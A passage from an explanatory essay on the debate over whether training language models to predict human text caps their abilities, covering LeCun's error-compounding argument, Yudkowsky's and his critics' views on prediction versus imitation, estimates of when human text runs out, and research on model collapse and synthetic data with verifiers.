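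The third assumption matters most. Critics replied almost at once that a model which reasons in writing can notice a wrong result and correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can go down as well as up. Part of the dispute is over what counts as leaving the tree. If a token leaves it only when no continuation could still be correct, most visible mistakes don't count and $e$ is tiny. Counting every mistake makes $e$ larger, but those mistakes are not final. The formula gives a steep decay only if it counts every mistake and treats each one as fatal.

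The argument also implies that longer answers should be worse, but when a model writes out its reasoning, its answers get longer and often better. LeCun told Gamble this was a very inefficient way to get a text predictor to approach reasoning. He may be right, but that is an objection to how much computation it takes.

LeCun's defenders had a better argument, taken from robotics. A robot that learns only by copying an expert rarely sees the expert in trouble, so it never learns to recover. One mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where another is more likely. By analogy, a language model would need a huge collection of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction. Human text contains some corrections, particularly on forums, where people think in public. Scientific papers usually leave out the false starts, so one defender expected models to do worse there.

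The same person tried GPT-4 on chess. Each turn, they gave it the full list of moves and told it to analyse the position and check that its chosen move was legal. It played legally for 24 moves, longer than its predecessor had. Then it lost track of the board, proposed three illegal moves, chose one and wrongly confirmed that it was legal. This is only one game, but it shows that checking an answer is not enough if the check relies on the same mistaken picture of the board. Reinforcement learning later trained models on their own attempts, which imitation does not do.

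### Measurements

Miranda proposed testing the formula against a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step the system goes off track with probability $e$ and gets back on with probability $r$. Its chance of being on track after $n$ steps is then

$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

When $r = 0$, this is LeCun's formula. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the chance settles at about 91%, whether the answer is 100 tokens long or 1,000. If this curve fitted real success rates better, LeCun's algebra would still be correct, but it would not describe real models.

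The post is a plan for such a test and reports no data. In a follow-up, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), Miranda wrote that a model with recovery "can fit reality far better", again without data. The proposed systems also include a checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the language Lean, so the test would cover more than a text predictor on its own. A checker that is itself a trained model also makes mistakes, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how seemingly harmless ones can grow into complete failures as the text gets longer. It offers a backtracking method that provably handles these errors better.

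Accuracy on long, repetitive tasks doesn't follow LeCun's curve either. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences, then collapsed around a certain length, faster than an exponential would. The curve that fitted best had an error rate that rose with the length of the task. This contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it makes long tasks harder than that assumption implies.

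Other experiments from 2025 suggest why. Researchers gave models a complete plan, so that they only had to carry out simple steps such as additions, and found that earlier mistakes in a model's output made later ones more likely. That is much what the robotics argument predicts. But the number of steps models could complete varied widely. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists 120 for DeepSeek's R1, 432 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and more than 1,000 for GPT-5. All of them write one token at a time, so that alone can't explain why R1 reached only 120 steps.

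The formula is still useful as an ideal case. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies it to reasoning steps instead of tokens, explicitly assuming that steps fail independently and that the answer is correct only if every step is. Miranda also suspects that the number of steps that build on one another matters more than the number of tokens.

He guesses that the models work anyway because the leading companies have kept lowering $e$, with more data, computation and training after pretraining, until $1/e$ exceeded the lengths users need. As circumstantial evidence, he recalls that in 2022 someone had to supervise essentially every step a model took, while by 2026 models routinely completed many-step tasks. Better recovery from mistakes could also produce this improvement, and overall success rates at a single length aren't enough to tell the two explanations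 apart.

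## 2022–2024: Replies that predicting people is harder than matching them

While LeCun was arguing that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, several writers on AI risk argued that it contains more than the people who wrote it know. For example, to predict a table of measurements perfectly, a model would have to know something about the thing measured, not just about the person who typed the table. If so, the abilities of the people who wrote the training text would not limit what a model could learn from it.

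### Text as a record of the world

janus, who had defended scaling against nostalgebraist, made this argument in the essay "Simulators" in September 2022. janus thought it a mistake to see GPT as an agent with goals, or as an oracle that tries to give true answers, and compared it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a clever person and a rock, and the same model can continue the words of a genius or a fool.

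janus argued that the limit on what a model can learn is "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the records together imply, though extracting it might be hard. This was a reply to people who think of GPT as a copyist and tend to assume that a copy can't outdo the best of the people copied. The essay's counterexample was the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded attempts at a task. janus said it equalled the best methods of its kind after training on random attempts. But those records include each attempt's score, so a user can ask for a high-scoring attempt, whereas ordinary text rarely comes with such a label.

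*The Limit of Language Models*, a post written to draw attention to janus's point, argues that GPT-3 models the world because it models language, and language itself models the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" is a more common phrase than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. The post lists the kinds of text that record the world most directly, such as log files, databases and experimental results. It also concedes to LeCun that people have probably never written down most of their practical skill, and that the text that exists may fit several possible universes, in which case even a perfect predictor could not tell which one is ours.

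The 2022 post "Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No." responds to a claim its author heard at a party, that language models could not exceed the people who wrote the internet. Suppose the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Even if a person put the games online, a model needs to play at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well. The author suggested treating the whole universe as the writer of the text, with humans as "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". They did not claim that a real GPT could learn to play this well, only that human authorship doesn't rule it out.

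A sceptic can answer this example by admitting that some text does not come from people, so a model that learned from Stockfish would only have matched an existing machine. Experimental results are harder to dismiss, because people wrote them up and perhaps nobody, human or machine, could have predicted them.

One commenter went further and argued that GPT-N might produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, if given a prompt announcing a thoroughly verified proof. This might happen even if nobody in the training data could have found the proof, provided that one might plausibly appear online one day. (Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge did prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but Claude's training went well beyond predicting text.) But in 2022 every existing text that announced such a proof was wrong, so the most likely continuation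 was another wrong proof, whatever the model was able to work out.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In April 2023, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting each next word in all the text on the internet. He asked whether the difficulty of this task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

Yudkowsky began with a list in which each entry gives a product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer of the list chose the primes and multiplied them, for example 89 and 97 to get 8,633. A predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to give 89 a high probability. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time. He did not expect GPT to do this either, but used the example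 to show that a predictor can need more intelligence than the writer did.

The same holds for a page that gives a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, which is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. A model could produce a convincing page by picking any text and computing its hash, but to predict an existing page it would have to recover the original text from the hash.

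Yudkowsky then turned to more ordinary writing, including news, experimental results and people's mistakes. He compared a model that predicts mistakes to an actress who can play someone's errors without being as error-prone herself. He added that people may spend hours or days on a piece of text, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in about 200 steps, or however many layers it has.

His last example was someone who, asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Anyone can do that. But imagine a mind that has read this person's entire social media history, hears the first three words and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. It would be far more capable than the speaker. (He added that GPTs were not at this level yet.)

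He concluded from this that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, which he called a "naked mathematical truth". Because the task also differs from being a human, he thought it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as people do. Here he disagreed with the idea of GPT as a simulator. He guessed that a mind predicting "mongo" would not work mostly by becoming the speaker, just as someone who predicts how a flint will chip does not do it mostly by behaving like a flint.

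People did hold the view he was arguing against. A commenter called BabyBeluga had heard skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must stop at the human level because the internet is human-level, and had seen the hash example change their minds. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post that makes the same argument he did, says its writer was confused about the question for a long time.

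### Objections from people who accepted the conclusion

Yudkowsky's two most detailed critics agreed with him that learning to predict text does not cap a model at human intelligence. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, called that claim clearly true but thought much of Yudkowsky's reasoning was confused or wrong.

Kulveit pointed out that brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions. So the differences that matter between GPTs and people are which data they predict, how they are built and how much computation they can use, not whether their task is unlimited.

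He also argued that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function would reward. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, but they can't do it. A system with limited resources would waste them trying to predict a person's random slips. But the easiest way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to go through the same faulty reasoning, which is much closer to imitation than what Yudkowsky's actress does.

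In the LessWrong thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit found that comparison uninformative because it sets an actual person against near-perfect prediction. He argued that if both tasks are judged by levels of performance already reached, a human and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task, so neither task is clearly harder.

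Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the problem using a game of rock-paper-scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing, and nobody would call it brilliant just because the game is hard. Christiano thought GPT-4's level of performance on its task was probably much easier to reach than humans' level of performance on theirs.

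He also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people or *by* predicting them. One test is to ask it to predict how a news story will turn out, then to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways, since a model has information about news stories that people don't. He wrote that at the limit of training, a model would barely need the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the balance between the two kinds of thinking would remain an empirical question.

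Whether imitation caps a model at human level depends heavily on where its ability comes from. Ability that comes from copying human reasoning should improve more slowly as the copy nears the original, but ability that a model develops to predict people need not slow down for that reason. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the second kind of ability is possible, but not how much of it a real model will have.

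When LessWrong's users later reviewed the best posts of 2023, a defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reduced its argument to the claim that text prediction keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. Kulveit accepted this but held that the sentence comparing the two tasks did not follow. The narrower claim is enough to refute the version of the objection based on the training objective, and Redwood's measurements support it. Another reviewer thought the topic was becoming less relevant, since by 2024 developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

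### What training rewards and what a model writes

If training succeeded completely, the model's probabilities would match human writing exactly. Text drawn from it would then look just like text by people, with the same proportion of mistakes. The model might have needed superhuman intelligence to achieve this match, but it would have used that intelligence to work out which human text comes next. So Yudkowsky can be right about what training rewards while the output version of the objection still stands.

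A commenter called titotal made this case with a hypothetical future GPT trained on every chess game played between people and none played by computers. Its training would focus on modelling the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, then the best human player, which would require a brilliant understanding of chess. But it would play like Carlsen, and Stockfish, which is designed only to find good moves, would beat it easily.

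Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the details. If the winner comes before the moves in many game records, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when prompted with a win for White. titotal did not rule this out but called it pattern matching on human games, and noted that GPT still made illegal moves.

Shlomi's point applies well beyond chess. The person who typed 8,633 already knew its factors, but a user who types the same number may not. A perfect predictor would give the user what the first person wrote next, and the user would learn factors they could not have worked out. Someone could also write the methods section of an experiment that nobody has run and let the model write the results. The output would look like ordinary human writing but contain information that no human had. This is the most promising way around the output version of the claim,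 but it works only if the model has learned to predict such results, and a real model may produce numbers that are only plausible.

Training a model to predict text can also make its output worse than a person's. Anyone with the right program can write a hash followed by the text it was computed from. A model could do the same by choosing a text internally, computing its hash and writing both, but a commenter in the *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thread explained why training discourages this. The chosen text would almost never be the one on the actual page, so the model gets a lower loss by giving every possible character of the hash equal probability. When asked for a pair, it then writes a random hash followed by unrelated text.

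In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested a more direct way to get superhuman output. If the network is smart enough, Sutskever said, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but a model that has learned how people's thoughts and characters lead to their actions could extrapolate how that person would act. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

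One reader who discussed the interview was not persuaded, and asked why companies would go to such lengths to collect human text if a model could learn just as much from any recording of the world. Language is so useful because people have already observed the world and condensed what they found. To go beyond that, a model has to gather observations itself, which is much slower, so the reader expected a "soft cap" near the human level. Sutskever's prompt has a similar weakness, since it can only bring out what the model has already learned about how greater ability works.

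Sam Bowman's 2023 survey, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gives a less speculative reason to expect models to beat people at some tasks: they train on far more text than anyone could read. His other reason, training on human ratings, goes beyond imitation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, defended a form of the claim in "On the future of language models" in December 2023. He wrote that base models naturally scale to around the human level, but not far past it, because they emulate human outputs. He considered it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range. A reader objected that Yudkowsky was basically right about how far text prediction can go, and that the training data includes text no human produced.

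Cotton-Barratt answered that larger base models might still do some superhuman things, but that the trend would break near the human level, because the main source of improvement would stop working and others, probably slower, would have to take over. None of the arguments about the limit of prediction refute this claim, and it fits well with the possibility that models get most of their useful ability by copying human reasoning. It is also hard to test, because developers changed how they trained their best models before anyone could see whether the trend for pure prediction would break.

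### Combining what different people know

Cunningham published his own analysis in October 2023. He had found surprisingly little written about the ceiling, and named Bowman's survey as an exception. Besides averaging out errors, answering like a specialist and combining facts, he described two other ways an imitator could beat the people it imitates. It can start from better assumptions and so find patterns that people miss, or it can use tacit knowledge, which people apply without being able to explain.

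He derived all five from a simple model. A question is a list of features, each equal to 1 or −1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them:

$$a = q_1 w_1 + q_2 w_2 + \dots + q_p w_p.$$

Nobody can see the weights, so people estimate them from the answers they have observed. A computer learns to predict what people write. If the computer learns from one person who records everything they have seen, and it starts from the same assumptions as that person, it ends up with exactly that person's beliefs, including the false ones. If the person records only some of what they have seen, the computer does worse.

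With two people, it can do better than either. Suppose the true weights are 5, 2 and 1, and Carla and Dan have each seen the answers to two questions.

| Question | True answer | Seen by |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | Carla and Dan |
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | Carla |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | Dan |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | nobody |

Carla can work out that the second weight is 2, but she knows only that the other two add up to 6. If she splits the 6 evenly, her guess for the last question is 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Dan knows that the third weight is 1 and that the others add up to 7, so he guesses 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. A computer with both records can work out all three weights and give the correct answer, 2. Averaging the two guesses gives −1.5.

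This works because Carla and Dan recorded only what they had seen. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down guesses for every other question, the computer would have learned the average of their beliefs and done worse than Carla on the question that only she had seen. He concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. The computer also had the big advantage of starting with the rule that answers are weighted sums, and most real questions don't follow such a simple rule.

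Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman results from imitation. GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably tell Catalan speakers things that none of them knew. He had no clear case of a language model outperforming people by making better assumptions, although simple statistical formulas have beaten experts at some clinical judgments since the 1950s. Evidence is scarce partly because many tests treat human answers as correct, so a model that outdid people would appear to be making mistakes. He suggested testing image models on blurred versions of photographs whose contents are known, because a model trained only on human labels might recognise a dog where people no longer could.

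### When the commonest answer is right

Averaging is the easiest of these mechanisms to test, but it helps only when the right answer is more common than any single error. Suppose 40% of writers answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly over four errors, 15% each. A model that has learned these proportions is right 40% of the time if it samples from them, but always right if it gives the most likely answer. If 45% of writers instead share one misconception and 40% are still right, the most likely answer is wrong, and a model that always gives it does worse than a writer picked at random.

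Developers can choose a point between these extremes with a setting called temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

In the first example, the right answer stays at 40% at a temperature of 1 and rises to 64% at 0.5 and 93% at 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator needs a low temperature to beat its best source, provided that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. At a temperature of 1 the imitator's average score is simply the mean of the experts' scores, and a mean can't be higher than the highest of them:

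$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, showing each model only games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, the rating Lichess gives new players. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They argue that a player rated 1000 often resembles a 1500 player who blunders at random, so the blunders average out, while the mistakes of 1500 players have more in common. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, which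 were probably the ones that decided games. The researchers say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

In 2025 experiments by Abreu and colleagues, language models were much better at choosing the right specialist than at combining what specialists know. With enough simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. The researchers then asked questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, such as where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows the author's birthplace. After training on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, the model got 34% of the two-expert questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the training text raised this to 37%,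 and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. Cunningham's computer combined Carla's and Dan's knowledge perfectly, but a real language model often failed to combine two facts even when both were in its training data. Abreu and colleagues did not study what they call skill discovery, so their results don't show whether a model can find something that none of its sources contained even in pieces.

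## 2023–2024: Running out of human text and training on model output

Yudkowsky and his critics argued about how much a model can learn from human text. The supply version of the objection is that progress levels off when human text runs out, because model-written text can't replace it. Developers had improved each generation of models partly by training it on more text. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

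### How much text there is

The best-known estimates come from *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published in 2022 and revised in June 2024. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from edited sources such as books and scientific papers. According to Epoch AI's summary of the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, the 2022 version predicted that developers would use all of this text by 2024. Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023) quotes a more cautious prediction from the 2022 version, that the stock would "almost surely be exhausted before 2027".

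The revision moved the median date to 2028. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than edited collections, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

A rough version of the new calculation goes like this. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text on each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That comes to about 440 trillion tokens. (Villalobos and colleagues give a median of 510 trillion, because they treat each of these numbers as uncertain.) They think that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to use and that repetition multiplies its value by three to five. Taking 20% and a factor of four gives

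$$510 \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion after $\ln 40/\ln 2.4 \approx 4.2$ years, in 2028. The full model also allows for limits on computing power, and its 80% range runs from 2026 to 2032.

Demand for training text grows so fast that finding more would hardly change the date when it runs out. Private messages and closed social networks could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using this text would be a grave breach of privacy. They also consider paying people to write. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

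Developers' training habits matter more. They often train a smaller model on more text than is ideal for the computation they use, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they use five times the ideal amount of text per weight, the stock lasts until 2027, and at a hundred times it lasts only until 2025. Villalobos now thinks the 2030s are more likely than 2028, according to Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*.

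None of this was a forecast that progress would stop. Epoch AI calculated that developers could keep training larger models on a fixed stock of text, and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more computation, before improvement levelled off. It expected them to have found other kinds of data by then or learned to use text more efficiently. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at 10%.

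Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, made the most quoted statement of the problem at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Weeks earlier, he had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said at the conference, according to the transcript accompanying CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He said that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and he called its text the fossil fuel of AI.

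Sutskever was predicting the end of a training method, though people often cite this as a prediction that AI was about to stall. He also thought that the existing data could take AI further, as Low (2024) records, and Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he expected future systems to reason and to act on their own. To conclude from his prediction that AI has a ceiling, a sceptic also has to show that nothing can replace human text.

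### Training models on models' text

Language models can produce enough text to train on. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. It is less clear how training on this text affects a model. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, compared such training to an engine choking on its own exhaust.

Anderson co-wrote *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), which made the worry famous. The paper examined what would happen to later GPTs once models had written much of the internet. It introduced the term "model collapse" and described two stages, in which models first lose information about rare cases and then settle on a narrow range of output that has little in common with the original text.

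*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the version of the work that *Nature* published in 2024, lists three sources of error. The main one is sampling. Suppose that one sentence in a million contains a certain phrase, and that a model writes a million sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a successor that copies the frequencies exactly will never write it. The other two sources are that the model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

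For their main experiment, they further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the next 64 after each block, producing a synthetic collection of the same size. They trained the next generation on that collection and continued for nine generations, repeating the whole experiment five times.

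The extra training lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on real Wikipedia articles from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points in later generations. When they mixed in a random 10% of it each time, the damage was minor. Even the worst models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before the extra training. But when given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

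### A bell curve that shrinks

The same thing happens without any language model. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, the bell curve, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw $n$ numbers from the fitted curve, fit another curve to them, and so on. The fitted variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

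This is slightly too small on average. The sample mean $\bar x$ is the average of these particular numbers, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. The shortfall is a factor of $1-1/n$ in each round, and after $t$ rounds

$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). With a million numbers in each sample, the same drop takes a million rounds.

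Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues used that formula and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. A 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 96%, so most chains drift downwards, while a few with a very large variance keep the average constant. For $n = 100$, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original with the corrected formula and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

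The expected value therefore understates how much the typical chain degrades. Nobody trains hundreds of chains of large models and averages them, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens in a single chain.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed how quickly information is lost when each model is trained on the previous one's output. The standard deviation of a normal distribution falls to about zero in roughly $n$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of samples drawn in each round. For a distribution over words, the time until a chain of models forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Over the few generations that anyone will train, models are therefore unlikely to lose common knowledge but could lose obscure facts almost immediately.

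### Keeping the old text

In both the Wikipedia experiment and the bell curve, each generation's data replace the previous generation's, whereas on the real internet new text is added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two cases in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The researchers then trained a new model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

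With replacement, the loss on real stories rose from round to round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The accumulating models also had more to read, so the researchers ran a version in which the new stories replaced the old but grew in number to match. Those models still got worse, only more slowly. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

Image models gave a less tidy result. Their error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

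The researchers also found out why accumulation helps in a case simple enough to solve, a chain of linear models that each learn from the earlier ones' noisy answers. Let $T$ be the number of examples per round, $d$ the number of input variables and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. With $c = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c.$$

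The data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they arrive, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the error is $100c$ with replacement and about $1.63c$ with accumulation.

This means that model-written text won't inevitably ruin future models, but it is less reassuring about running out of text. In these formulas, $c$ is the error after the first round, which uses only real data. Every later round increases the error, though only by a bounded amount, so a developer who followed this procedure would avoid collapse but would not improve on the first model.

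The error also rose faster with stories sampled at a temperature of 0.3 than with stories sampled at 1. Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite in chess, where a low temperature let a model play better than its teachers. Picking the most probable move removes blunders, but a collection of the most probable sentences leaves out most of what people write about. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shumailov and colleagues had generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which may have sped up the loss of variety.

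Many models also train on web text from other models, not just from their own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats this as a network. A model can train only on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources. The danger comes from unstable sources, whose errors spread to every model downstream.

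### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement was over what "model collapse" meant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three require error on real data to rise, by any amount in one, catastrophically in another and without limit in the third. Four concern the output: variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases disappear, distinct kinds of data vanish or blur together, or the models start to make things up. In the eighth, extra data bring less improvement than they used to.

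The same chart can therefore support opposite conclusions. In an experiment with a face-image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original paper called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the chart as evidence that models avoid collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The Wikipedia experiment has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. Later models also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. This counts as collapse if the term means making things up, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

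They forecast that developers who keep their old data will not see a catastrophic rise in error, but that models will lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much. They consider total collapse a remote possibility. In a simple model, the expected number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data, and with as much text as the web holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing it. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep improving their filters, which a critic could question.

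### Can a model learn anything from itself?

To replace human text, model output has to do more than leave the next model unharmed. It has to make it better, and there is a general argument that it can't. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $D$ the training text and $S$ the text that a model writes after training on $D$. The model knows about $W$ only through $D$. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then says that

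$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I(W;S)$ measures how much $S$ reveals about $W$. However much the model writes, its text contains no more information about the world than the text it learned from.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) extends this argument by defining forgetting to include any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output. Degradation is then inevitable, but only by definition, and the researchers call the explanation tautological.

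The inequality is correct, but it assumes that only the model affects $S$, which is not true when a checker is used. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, which a standard program can calculate exactly. The model produced 50 candidate answers for each new matrix. The candidate it ranked highest was within 1% of the truth for 19.2% of the matrices, while at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4%. So the model often produced a good answer but could not identify it. Generating more candidates did not improve the model's own selection.

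A developer who can recognise a model's good answers can train the next model on only those. Choosing one of 50 candidates adds at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits of information, but the developer can make such choices millions of times.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed a simple yes-or-no task in which a share $p$ of the model's answers is wrong, and the checker keeps right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Given unlimited data, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if

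$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and perfectly wrong if $p$ is above that value. The condition just says that more right answers than wrong ones survive. Suppose that 70% of the answers are wrong, and that the checker keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 27 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and the next model learns the task. Without the checker, it would learn to give the wrong answer every time. Real tasks don't flip so abruptly, since nobody has unlimited data.

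In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues used models to check news summaries. Meta's Llama-3 was worse than the older Llama-2 at selecting among summaries that Llama-2 had written, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* also finds that an outside checker, human or machine, can prevent collapse and perhaps produce improvement instead, because the checker adds information. However, a better model can serve as the checker only if someone has already built it.

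Tools and experiments bring more outside information into the training loop. When a model runs a program it wrote, the output shows whether the program works. A chemist who tests a compound proposed by a model learns something that may not be in any existing text. Developers can then train the next model on these results.

The inequality also ignores the computation needed to work things out. Under it, 8,633 and its factors, 89 and 97, count as the same information, because anyone with unlimited time could get from one to the other. In the same sense, the rules of chess contain the best move in every position. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who had won, and became stronger than any human player. Training gave it no information about chess that the rules didn't already imply, but made that implicit information usable. Villalobos and colleagues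 cite it as a case where self-made data worked, along with AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems purely from synthetic examples.

So the argument is weakest in mathematics, programming and games, where much follows from a few rules and a computer can check the result. Developers soon exploited this on a large scale by using reinforcement learning to train language models on checkable answers. The argument still holds for facts that nobody has recorded and that don't follow from anything recorded. For example, a model can't learn how many fish live in an unsurveyed lake by training on text it generated. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from the real world to surpass what people know about it.

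### Synthetic text in pretraining

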